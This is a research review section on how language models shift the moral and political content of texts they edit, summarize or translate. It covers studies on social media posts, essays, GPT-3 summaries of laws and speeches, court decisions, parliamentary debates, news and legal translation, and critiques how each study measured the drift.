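Greco and colleagues tested 12 open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were standard versions of Llama 3.1, Phi-3.5, Mistral, EuroLLM, Qwen2.5, Yi-1.5, Falcon3 and Aya Expanse. The other four were "abliterated" models, which lack the usual mechanism for refusing requests. The models edited 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news passages, half of them with moral content and half without. The basic prompt asked for a revision, a rewrite or a continuation and didn't mention morality. Another version also told the models to emphasize any moral content. The table gives the range of the 12 models' averages.

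| Instruction | v-shift | h-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Rewrite and emphasize any moral content | 0.19 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

Revising or rewriting a text barely changed its overall moral intensity, but it reversed the order of about one to two and a half of the ten pairs of foundations on average. Some of that reordering is probably noise. When a text strongly expresses only one foundation, six of the ten pairs compare foundations it barely expresses, and a slight change of wording could reverse their order. The study had no human editors, so it is unclear how much reordering people would have caused.

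The changes also had no common direction. Greco and colleagues saw no single moral foundation that models systematically altered across tasks. In a small check, GPT-4o's rewrites largely preserved the moral content. This is mildly reassuring, because plain rewriting is the closest of these tasks to paraphrase.

Continuing a text made it much more moralized. If the original had no moral content, the continuation often added some, mostly related to authority and loyalty. Models often add an explanation or a closing comment to a summary, even though a summary is not supposed to continue its source, and these additions could introduce new values. GPT-3's warning about gun confiscation was arguably more of a continuation than a summary.

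Asking for emphasis also had a large effect, so a prompt such as "bring out the values in this passage" is risky. Models were much better at strengthening values than at toning them down. When the prompt asked for a revision that intensified one named foundation, v-shift ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. When the prompt asked for a weaker version, v-shift ranged from −0.21 to 0.06, and two models made the text slightly more moralized.

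Other tests also found that most moral content survives editing. *Secret Keepers* (2024) examined the links between people's moral foundations and the words they used. Most of these links remained after a model rewrote the texts, and Gemini and GPT-3.5 preserved more of them than Llama 2 did.

Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English tweets and Reddit posts into Polish. People had already labelled the originals by foundation, and Skórski measured how well a classifier could recover those labels in each language. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random post that expresses a foundation above a random one that doesn't. AUROC typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between English and Polish.

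The result is good evidence that Claude's translation didn't distort the moral content haphazardly, but it is only weak evidence against drift in a consistent direction. AUROC depends only on how posts rank against each other, so it would not have changed if the translation had weakened authority by the same amount in every post.

### What the five categories leave out

Each score combines a virtue with its vice, so "obey the king" and "defy the king" may both score highly on authority/subversion. A translation that turned one into the other could leave all five scores unchanged, with v-shift and h-shift at zero.

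Some values have no score. *Moral Combat* (2026) notes that researchers later added a sixth foundation, liberty/oppression, but that the theory's standard questionnaire measures only the original five. Greco and colleagues also used five. Omitting liberty is a serious gap for constitutions, which often exist to limit government power. In the firearms example, GPT-3 put the owner's liberty above public safety, and none of the five scores measures liberty. They might count the output's concern with self-defence as care.

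A broad category can also hide a conflict between the values it combines. In the Reddit data, people had labelled equality and proportionality separately, but Greco and colleagues merged both into fairness. Under that scheme, a summary that changed "equal shares for all" to "shares according to work" could keep the same fairness score, even though the two phrases express opposing positions in an old argument about justice.

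The categories may not suit every culture either. Skórski describes the foundations as universal but adds that cultures differ in how sensitive they are to each and how they express it. Nearly all the labelled texts for training classifiers are in English, and many come from arguments about American politics. A classifier trained on them might detect sanctity in a tweet about marriage but miss it in a rule about ritual washing. It might also score a duty to support one's parents as authority when people in the tradition see it as care or gratitude. Before choosing categories, testers should ask experts in the tradition which values each passage involves.

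### Scoring support for a position

A scale for a single issue avoids some of these problems because it has two opposite ends. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) scored texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty, feminism and atheism. They asked nine models to turn one-sentence arguments into social media posts or to improve existing posts, and told each one to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and all but GPT-5.6 Luna were open-weight.

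Five embedding models scored each text by comparing it with the average embeddings of human-written texts for and against the position. The team combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The bias is the edited version's score minus the original's. A regression then estimated the average bias on each topic, controlling for the original stance, the wording of the prompt and repeated edits of the same text. The team aimed for equal numbers of texts from each side, so shifts caused by flattening alone would largely cancel out.

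Most combinations of model and topic had a significant bias. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary of their own study, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that models tended to be biased towards gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

These directions don't neatly fit one ideology. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, perhaps because improving a post often makes it more cheerful. Cheerful wording can look like support for the topic. This effect can't explain the shift against the death penalty, but it could inflate other results. Researchers could check for it by scoring the same edits for support of "gun control" and then of "gun rights". A real lean would raise one score and lower the other, while cheerfulness could raise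 both.

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side because they assumed users wouldn't publish them. They reported these edits separately, as a share of the posts that started on each side. The assumption is reasonable for posts, whose authors know what they meant. But someone reading a translated law may have no way to notice a reversal, so a drift test should include these cases.

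| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on gun control and feminism were still very one-sided. Its reversals on atheism leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Some reversals are obvious. One sarcastic post called cracking ice alarming and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral's version made the alarm sincere and changed the hashtag to "#ClimateAction". Another post argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible. Llama's version suggested that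 people who call miracles impossible limit God's power.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write its own opinion on every topic. The stated opinions and the editing biases had a correlation of 0.41, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. On atheism the two conflicted: the models wrote favourably about it, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing its renderings.

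### Separating flattening from directional drift

To study how edited opinions spread through a social network, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect of an edit with a straight line:

output = m × input + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν (nu) is the neutral point, the one position that an edit leaves unchanged, and m is the share of a text's distance from that point that remains after the edit.

If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a text at 0.2 moves to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and a text at 0.9 moves to 0.86. Both move a fifth of the way toward 0.7. Because m is below 1, the texts end up closer together, which is flattening. If ν were 0.5, flattening would be the only effect. With ν at 0.7, a text exactly in the middle also moves up to 0.54, and any two texts equally far from the middle on opposite sides move up by an average of 0.04, which is the directional drift.

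The line is another way of writing the earlier rough model, d = a − k·s + e, with k = 1 − m and a = (1 − m)(2ν − 1). In this example, k is 0.2 and a is 0.08. The drift of 0.04 becomes 0.08 in that model because its scale, from −1 to +1, is twice as long.

To estimate m, a tester can plot each rendering's score against its source's score and fit a line, whose slope is m. For directional drift, the distance a text at 0.5 moves is safer to report than the neutral point ν, which is unstable when m is close to 1 because it equals the line's intercept divided by 1 − m. With an intercept of 0.02, ν is 0.2 if m is 0.90, 0.4 if m is 0.95, and 2, far off the scale, if m is 0.99.

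Random errors in the source scores also make the slope too shallow. If errors account for a fifth of the variation in those scores, a perfect set of renderings will have a slope of about 0.8 and look flattened. Random errors affect the average shift across a balanced set of texts much less, because they tend to cancel. Scoring human renderings the same way would show how much of the apparent flattening comes from the scorer.

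The team assumes in its formula that m is below 1, but editing can also push texts apart. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had about 10,000 people rate paragraphs on British political issues without knowing that AI had written some of them. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced the AI versions, and the original writers could edit them. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. If writers on both sides seem more extreme, the effect is like a slope above 1. A tester should therefore estimate the slope from the data.

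The distortions averaged 4.8 points across 20 qualities when the model rewrote the writer's full paragraph, and 10.5 points when it had only a number for the writer's position. In a follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no statistically significant effect on the added extremity, which was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it.

Röttger and colleagues also found that the AI versions were more alike than the originals on most qualities, partly because the weakest writing changed most. Hesitant writers gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while writers who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Renderings can therefore become both more uniform and more forceful. In a legal text, cautious recommendations might sound almost as firm as the duties beside them.

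### How human edits compare with a model's

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people and language models changed the same text, which neither the moral foundations test nor the stance test does. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Each student had revised a draft after getting expert feedback. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then edited the same drafts, with and without the feedback.

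Abdulhai and colleagues turned every version into an embedding and plotted how far and in which direction it had moved from the draft. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' general revisions moved them farther and in nearly the same direction, into an area of the plot with no human essays.

This looks like directional drift, but it is hard to tell what the direction represents. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, and the models made the essays more formal, cutting pronouns by 40% to 60%. That shared change in style could move the embeddings in the same direction without changing any essay's argument. The team believes the edits also made the essays more supportive of self-driving cars, but gives examples rather than a count. Scoring how much each essay supports or opposes self-driving cars would give a clearer answer.

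The comparison also favours the students, who were revising their own work and knew what they had meant. A fairer human baseline for translations and summaries would be someone other than the author who has only the text.

Grammar-only edits should leave an essay's meaning unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that even these edits changed it significantly, but their measurements are less alarming than that suggests. Without feedback, the three models moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding. With feedback, Gemini moved them by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini by 0.042, but the feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that acted on it would have had good reason to change the content.

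On a second embedding, the edits that the team calls "minimal" moved the essays by 0.2 to 0.35, much further than grammar edits, which moved them by about 0.04 to 0.05. But the "minimal" prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows more than minimal changes.

Even when the average shift is small, a single edit can change a writer's meaning. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so that it contradicted the conclusion, and dropped "perhaps". An embedding score might hardly change, but a clause-by-clause check should catch the reversal.

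In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those without access to one. The model may have flattened their views, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. The task could also explain why these results differ from those of Röttger and colleagues, whose writers gave the model a position to express. Someone who asks for an essay on happiness may not. Most normative texts supply a position, so the risk of exaggeration deserves as much attention as that of flattening.

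### Bias in the scorer

All the automatic scores depend on the classifier treating originals and renderings alike, and it may not, because models write in a recognizable style. Abdulhai and colleagues found that general edits used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. A moral foundations classifier could score emotional wording as stronger values, and a stance classifier could label positive wording as support.

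Greco and colleagues used only texts on which ME2-BERT agreed exactly with human labels, to keep their scores reliable. This left 10,490 of the 80,700 texts with moral content (13%), presumably the easiest to classify. This check covered only the originals, because nobody labelled the edited versions.

The choice of classifier also affects the result. On the selected texts, ME2-BERT and a similar classifier, MoralBERT, agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the foundation. ME2-BERT and MoralStrength, which relies on a list of moral words, agreed about as often as chance would produce, with a kappa of −0.07 to 0.08. *MFTCXplain* (2025) gives another reason to distrust word lists, because the link between the moral words people use and their moral concerns is inconsistent across foundations.

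The stance classifiers of Tsirtsis and colleagues were right about 87% of the time on tweets and 90% on one-sentence arguments. They were least accurate on feminism, at 82%, which is also the topic on which Gemma reversed the most posts. Random mistakes can't explain why Gemma appeared to reverse 60.8% of the posts against feminism and only 0.4% of those in favour. If the classifiers tend to score polished writing as more favourable, that could explain part of the gap.

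As a check, the team told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the measured biases moved in the expected directions. This shows that the classifiers can detect a change of slant, but classifiers with a constant error would detect it too, so the check doesn't show that they read zero when there is no slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human participants would help to correct for classifier errors.

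A tester can estimate the classifier's error by having people score a sample of originals and renderings without knowing which is which. Suppose the classifier measures an average shift of +0.06, but compared with the human scores, it rates the originals 0.01 too high and the renderings 0.05 too high. Then 0.04 of the measured shift comes from the classifier's error, and the real drift is about 0.02.

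### From posts and essays to normative texts

A post usually expresses an opinion, while a statute makes rules and may never argue for them. "No person may possess a firearm without a licence" restricts gun owners but contains no argument for gun control. A classifier trained on arguments might place it near the middle, or score it by its subject rather than its rule. Similarly, in the atheism data, one person joked that so many people had asked about them becoming a vicar that it might happen. The post scored 0.23, which counts as opposing atheism, although it takes no view on whether God exists. Such a classifier could score almost any passage of scripture as opposed to atheism and miss a change in what the passage teaches.

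The instructions were different too. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for posts to be improved, polished or made more engaging, which encourages stronger wording. Asking for an accurate translation of a treaty might produce much less drift, while asking for a short summary might produce more, because qualifications are easy to cut.

An average score for a long text can also hide the loss of individual clauses. For example, a constitution may protect free speech in one article and let the government restrict it in another. If a summary drops both, the average could stay the same even though the summary no longer shows how the constitution balances the two. Testers should therefore score individual clauses, together with any exceptions to them.

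Researchers can adapt the stance method to laws by building the scale around the conflict that the law addresses. For firearms, 0 could mean that public safety always takes priority and 1 that the owner's liberty always does. Experts would place a mix of strict and permissive clauses on the scale, along with renderings of them, without knowing which were originals and which were renderings. A classifier or judge model would be ready for use only if it matched the experts on clauses it had not seen, and did so equally well for originals and renderings. If no model can do this, people will have to judge a smaller sample by hand, as Johnson and colleagues did when they compared the values in GPT-3's output with results from the World Values Survey.

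## What tests on laws and political texts have found

The GPT-3 summary that turned an Australian gun law into a call to resist it came from a 2021 study in which Johnson and colleagues tested the model on a dozen texts, including laws, speeches, a UN convention and a passage of feminist philosophy. Other teams have since tested newer models on court decisions, parliamentary debates and legal terms. Most of these studies measured something close to interpretive drift but not drift itself, and few compared the models with people.

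### GPT-3's summaries

The seven members of the team had ties to ten countries and spoke six languages between them. Each picked well-known texts from places they knew, looking for a clear value that might clash with mainstream American opinion. They gave the texts to Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, with one of two preset prompts. One added "tl;dr:" after the text, as internet users do before summarizing a long post. The other said a second grader had asked what the text meant.

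The team ran each English text through the model six times, three with each prompt, and limited each output to 250 tokens. It did more runs for texts in other languages, some of them on its own English translations. The team members then read the outputs together and decided whether each had kept the original value. OpenAI was updating the model during the tests without documenting the changes, so nobody can repeat them exactly.

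| Text | Outputs | Kept the value, by the team's count |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms act | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 20 | 6 |
| French report on secularism, 2003 | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The counts are rough. For Merkel's speech, the journal version lists 6 faithful outputs, 10 that drifted and 5 that were nonsensical or irrelevant, which add up to 21.

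Some outputs seriously misrepresented the source. De Beauvoir's passage is an ironic portrait of a man who wants a woman to submit to him freely, but only after a struggle. In one output, it became a claim that women find "nice guys" boring and prefer dangerous men. Another output copied the passage and added that it was a call to rape. Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, was defending her decision to admit over a million refugees, but in one output the speaker favoured limiting immigration for humanitarian and economic reasons.

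The French report called laïcité, the country's principle of secularism, a source of national unity and a guarantee of individual freedom. According to one output, the French government was not a democracy and feared the rise of Islamism. Another, written in French, called Muslims a threat to France.

### Did the errors have an American accent?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 often replaced a text's values with American ones. Over 93% of the model's training text was in English, much of it from the United States. The researchers also compared the outputs with the World Values Survey, which polls people in more than 120 countries.

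The survey supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Of those surveyed, 28.3% of Americans but only 4.7% of Australians said they had carried a weapon for security. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5% of Americans and 51.2% of Australians chose freedom. The countries do differ, but a majority in both chose freedom, so a text that puts freedom first isn't distinctively American.

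The immigration figures are weaker still. The team compares the 32% of Americans who thought immigration increases unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed. Both numbers could come from the same country, with the remaining 18% undecided. The same is true of the other pair, in which 45.2% of Americans wanted employers to favour nationals over immigrants and 46.2% of Germans did not.

The errors on laïcité also differed, with some outputs attacking France for restricting religion and others attacking Muslims. The team attributes the first kind to American ideas about religious freedom and the second to American fears after the September 2001 attacks. Both explanations are possible, but if American influence can explain opposite errors, that explanation is hard to disprove. France also has its own anti-Muslim writing, which GPT-3 could have learned from its French training data.

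The team's choice of texts explains part of the result. If every source is far from American opinion, even random errors will mostly land closer to it. A fairer set would have included texts that express majority American values, such as a US state's gun-rights clause, to test whether GPT-3 moved those away from American opinion just as often.

The set did contain an American speech, Malcolm X's "The Ballot or the Bullet" from 1964, which argued that politicians took Black votes and gave nothing in return. GPT-3 repeatedly responded that the Democrats were the party of slavery and the Ku Klux Klan. It handled at least one American text as badly as any foreign one, but Malcolm X was not a mainstream figure, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

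The journal version's appendix makes the pattern look more consistent than it may have been. Apart from the UN and UNESCO texts, it contains only texts whose value changed in at least one of six English runs or one of three in another language. If one output in ten changed a text's value for reasons unrelated to culture, a text with six runs would still have a 47% chance of being included, and one with 20 runs would have an 88% chance. The journal version also leaves out two texts mentioned in the 2022 version. A speech by Tarana Burke, founder of the #MeToo movement, kept its value, and GPT-3 mostly repeated a Colombian Indigenous manifesto.

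Johnson and colleagues expect to be accused of cherry-picking. They compare their method to beachcombing and say their examples are illustrative, not statistically representative. This is a reasonable way to explore a new system, and it found failures that nobody had documented. But it can't support the claim that values shifted "along predictable cultural axes", because testing that claim requires a sample in which some other pattern could have appeared.

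### A model that continued its input

In 2021 GPT-3 had very little training in following instructions. It mostly continued whatever text it received, and a summary was only one possible continuation. One output on a UNESCO text about AI and the climate breaks off mid-phrase with "I'm a big fan of plain language", then continues about habitat restoration. GPT-3 was probably imitating a web page about clear writing. Another output repeats the same two sentences, about what Western men and women want, until it reaches the token limit.

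These outputs show what kind of web page GPT-3 associated with a gun law or a report on secularism, which makes them interesting evidence about its training data. They are much weaker evidence about a current model, which has been trained extensively to do what the prompt asks.

GPT-3 also lacked information the team had. Johnson and colleagues describe the value in Merkel's speech as a duty of wealthy countries to take in refugees. But the excerpt they print only describes what refugees endure and then says that "clear principles" from the constitution must apply. It ends before naming any. The output "we must decide who comes to us" contradicts the speech but doesn't clearly contradict the excerpt. Some of the ten outputs the team counted as drift may have been guesses about the missing part.

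### Slips by people

The study had no human baseline, but two errors in the papers themselves hint at what one might have found. For example, Merkel says in German that most of us, fortunately, don't know the exhaustion of fleeing, but in the English translation printed beside the results, most of us do. The journal version's appendix translates the sentence correctly.

The other slip is in how the 2022 version quotes the firearms output. GPT-3 wrote that the government wanted to ban "all automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns", but this version shortens that to "all [guns]", which makes the output seem more extreme than it was.

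People who were fluent in the languages and looking for this kind of change still dropped a "not" and widened a ban. Two errors are too few to estimate an error rate, and neither is as serious as GPT-3's worst inventions. But a reversal of meaning in a model's summary doesn't by itself show that the model is worse than a person.

### Were the UN texts really more stable?

In the journal version, Johnson and colleagues claim that GPT-3 preserved the values in texts drafted by many countries. They suggest this may be because having many authors spreads a text's values across several cultural perspectives, and because consensus wording leaves little room for reinterpretation. They propose that developers use such texts as reference points when training and evaluating models.

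The excerpt from the women's convention covers equal rights within marriage, including the right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have. The team counts seven of the eight printed outputs as faithful, but two clearly aren't. One is "The right to an abortion is a human right", although the excerpt doesn't mention abortion. In the other, the UN has many opinions about how to treat women "and they are all bad". Several of the remaining six omit the state's duty to act, and two mention only women's rights, although the convention requires equality between women and men.

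The abortion output is also evidence against an American lean. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.8% of Americans rated abortion at 5 or below on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). If GPT-3 had drifted toward that opinion, its output would have moved in the opposite direction.

The 2022 version reports the opposite finding for the same convention. It lists the convention among the texts whose values changed and describes the outputs as leaning toward "pro-life" views, but none of the eight outputs in the journal version leans that way. It also reports three to five runs per test, while the journal version reports six or more. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) explains that she re-examined the raw data and completely rewrote the paper. That may account for the change, but neither version explains what happened to the "pro-life"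 outputs. The 2022 version had more than 240 citations by March 2026, so its finding may be more widely known than the correction.

The UNESCO text is a clearer case. It says that people who work with AI must comply with environmental law and should reduce AI's environmental impact. According to the 2022 version, GPT-3 performed best on this text. Yet the seven outputs, as printed in the journal version, keep the general topic but never mention a duty to comply with the law. Three mention AI's energy use. Two others praise AI as a tool for conservation or for tackling climate change, which is almost the reverse of the text's subject, and one says only that the future of AI is bright but has challenges. The table prints only highlights, so an omitted sentence may have mentioned the law.

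The team apparently counted a value as stable if the output still approved of protecting the environment. Most of the outputs meet that standard, but they don't tell readers what their obligations are.

The team's counts don't show that UN texts fail less often than national ones. The convention had one failure in eight outputs and the firearms act had two in six. If both texts were equally likely to fail, the convention would have at most one of the three failures 38% of the time by chance. The convention and the firearms act were both English legal texts, while de Beauvoir, Merkel and the secularism report came from other languages and genres. Language or genre could therefore explain the contrast just as well as the number of countries that drafted each text could.

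### Court decisions summarized for different readers

A model may also slant a summary to suit the person asking for it. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models from 2024, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private-law disputes.

Each model wrote four summaries of every decision, for a total of 1,600. One prompt only asked for a summary. The other three told the model it was a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. In private-law cases, the roles were a judge and a lawyer for each side. For comparison, the team used experts' summaries of the same decisions, written for Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

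To measure slant, judge models labelled the facts and the legal reasoning in each decision as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party. That party was the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones. The judge models then checked which points each summary contained, and the team calculated

slant = share of favourable points included − share of unfavourable points included

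The table gives the results for criminal cases in percentage points. A positive figure is in the defence's favour. The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-4o as judge and the second from a version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Summary written for | Slant in facts | Slant in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No stated role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
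| Defence lawyer | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |
| Readers of the expert blog | +1.2 / +4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 |

It makes more sense to compare the models' summaries with the experts' than with a standard of zero slant, because the experts' summaries also had a negative slant in reasoning. The prosecution won 57% of these cases, and any good summary has to explain why the winner won.

By that comparison, the role had a modest effect on content. Defence summaries favoured the defence more than prosecution summaries did, by about 7 points in the reasoning and 1 or 2 points in the facts. The facts in the defence summaries were no more slanted than those in the experts' summaries, and somewhat less slanted than those in summaries with no role. In criminal cases, the gap between the two sides was larger and more consistent in the reasoning than in the facts, although Cho and colleagues emphasize the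 selective use of facts.

Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much bigger difference. They read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal, and judged whether each one favoured the defence or plaintiff. They judged all of o1's defence summaries to be favourable to the defence, compared with under 20% of its prosecution summaries. The sample is tiny, and agreement between the three was only moderate for criminal cases (κ = 0.47) and fair for private ones (κ = 0.28). Still, two summaries can include much the same points but favour opposite sides through order, emphasis and rebuttal, which a measure that only counts points will miss.

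However, the models had been told to argue. The prompt for defence lawyers asked for arguments that support the client and for replies to likely counterarguments. A human lawyer given those instructions would also write a slanted summary, so the result shows that the models followed them. Cho and colleagues worry about a subtler case, in which an assistant infers from earlier conversations that a user is a prosecutor and slants its summaries without being asked. Their study doesn't test this, but another could by making the same neutral request from accounts with different histories.

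The summaries most relevant to ordinary readers are those with no stated role. In criminal cases, their slant in reasoning was within a point of that in the experts' summaries. In private-law cases, it was −11.0 or −9.4 points, depending on the judge model, compared with −1.4 or −3.1 for the experts' summaries. So the summaries with no stated role left out much more of the reasoning that favoured the plaintiff than the experts' summaries did.

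Plaintiffs lost most of these cases, and the plain summaries were shorter than the experts', averaging 273 to 380 words compared with 468. A model with limited space may drop the loser's good points first, in which case a word limit would create directional drift toward whoever won. The estimates varied by around five points depending on how the team set up the measurement, so this explanation needs testing before anyone relies on it.

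An earlier check in the same study shows how a bias score can mislead. The model o3-mini rated o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they omitted compared with the blog. Defence summaries averaged about 7.0, but summaries for an impartial judge averaged 6.5, so most of the defence score must reflect ordinary omission.

### Parliamentary debates that lose their opposition

Debates show why lawmakers accepted or resisted a rule, and a summary can misrepresent their reasons even if it reports the rule correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of two European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku wrote the summaries when prompted for a comprehensive summary.

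The team treated each provision under debate as a claim and had Haiku decide which arguments supported or attacked it. Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and the arguments move it up or down:

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (V⁺ − V⁻)

V⁺ is the combined force of the supporting arguments, and V⁻ is that of the attacking ones. Each argument has an initial force of 0.2. If nobody answers them, n arguments on one side have a combined force of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so each extra argument adds less than the one before. A provision that scores above 0.5 has net support, and one that scores below 0.5 has net opposition.

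| | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions that kept their net support or opposition | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Average share of arguments in favour, original debate | 53% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Average share of arguments in favour, summary | 52% | 58% | 52% | 65% |

One provision in the second debate called for the EU to continue its programme to improve regulation. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slight opposition. It rose to 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which had three arguments for the provision and one against. Sonnet's summary kept more of the criticism and scored 0.54. BERTScore, the embedding measure, was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all four summaries, so it did not detect these changes in strength.

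Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the summaries present contested provisions as widely supported. This looks right for Haiku, because the share of arguments in favour also rose in both debates. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet, because that share barely changed.

Some of the rise in strength may come from the formula. In a debate with 20 arguments for a provision and 10 against, the strength is 0.55, because both sides are already close to the maximum force of 1. A summary that keeps arguments in the same proportion, four for and two against, gives 0.62, so the provision appears to gain support because the text got shorter. This effect is too small to produce a value of 0.89, but it could account for many of the smaller shifts.

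The test for net support is also very sensitive near the middle of the scale. In a sample of seven provisions from the second debate, four had a strength of 0.50 after rounding, so a single argument could change the result for any of them. Haiku's labels for which arguments support or attack each other add noise, because they matched human labels only 68% of the time. Two human coders agreed 77% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. With only two debates and no human-written summaries, the study is better at demonstrating a method than at estimating how often models leave out the opposition.

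Work from the same research programme suggests one possible explanation for missing criticism. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summaries of European Parliament debates left out speakers depending on when they spoke, which language they used and which party they belonged to. Claude models in particular covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more fully. This is directional drift in which speakers are represented, and it could arise even if every sentence in the summary were accurate.

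### News summaries

Larger studies of news, which isn't normative but does contain political positions, mostly suggest that summaries flatten those positions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared articles with the summaries that AI browsers produced. Summaries were less ideological than the originals at similar rates on both sides, for 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones. Of 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries.

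*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency toward centrist framing across nine models. However, the study used a single evaluator to score every summary, and the models it tested also rated the original articles as more centrist than they were. If the evaluator has the same bias, its scores will overstate how far the summaries shift toward the center.

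Combining several articles gave a different result. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models received equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles, so a balanced model would lean each way about a third of the time. Llama 3 models leaned right 50% to 56% of the time. Small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but the largest leaned centre-right. Evidently, models do not all share one political lean, and a finding about one model may not hold for a larger version.

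Many readers would welcome a calmer version of a partisan article, but a calmer version of a strict prohibition is wrong.

### Translating legal terms and laws

There are more tests of legal translation than of legal summarization, but most of the translation tests measure the quality of terms or sentences. *Large language models in high-stakes Arabic-to-English legal translation* (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.2 with DeepSeek-V3 on 100 terms from Palestinian criminal judgments. The terms recurred in a 120,000-word collection and mattered for legal doctrine or procedure. Each model received the full sentence around a term and translated it once. Two accredited translators rated the results on a three-point scale and recorded the type of each error.

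ChatGPT was significantly more accurate than DeepSeek and made no critical errors. DeepSeek distorted the legal concept notably more often. The two also made different kinds of errors, such as paraphrasing a term too loosely or translating its structure too literally.

ChatGPT's lack of critical errors in 100 terms is encouraging, but its true rate of critical errors could still be up to about 3%, and a long judgment may contain dozens of such terms. Recurrent terms are also probably easier to translate than rare ones because they tend to have established translations. A translation can also get every term right but change an obligation ("shall") into a permission ("may").

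In *TransLaw* (2025), several model agents translated Hong Kong judgments from English to Chinese, consulting a legal glossary and revising each other's work, and professional translators evaluated the results. The paper reports that earlier tests had found poor choices of legal words and invented terms. A glossary directly addresses both problems, but it can't show whether an exception in the translation still applies to the right rule.

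*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection that includes statutes, with over 180,000 translation pairs from Swiss laws, case headnotes and press releases in the Swiss languages and English. General models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated all three types well. Specialized translation systems did very well on laws but worse on headnotes, perhaps because statutes use more standard phrases.

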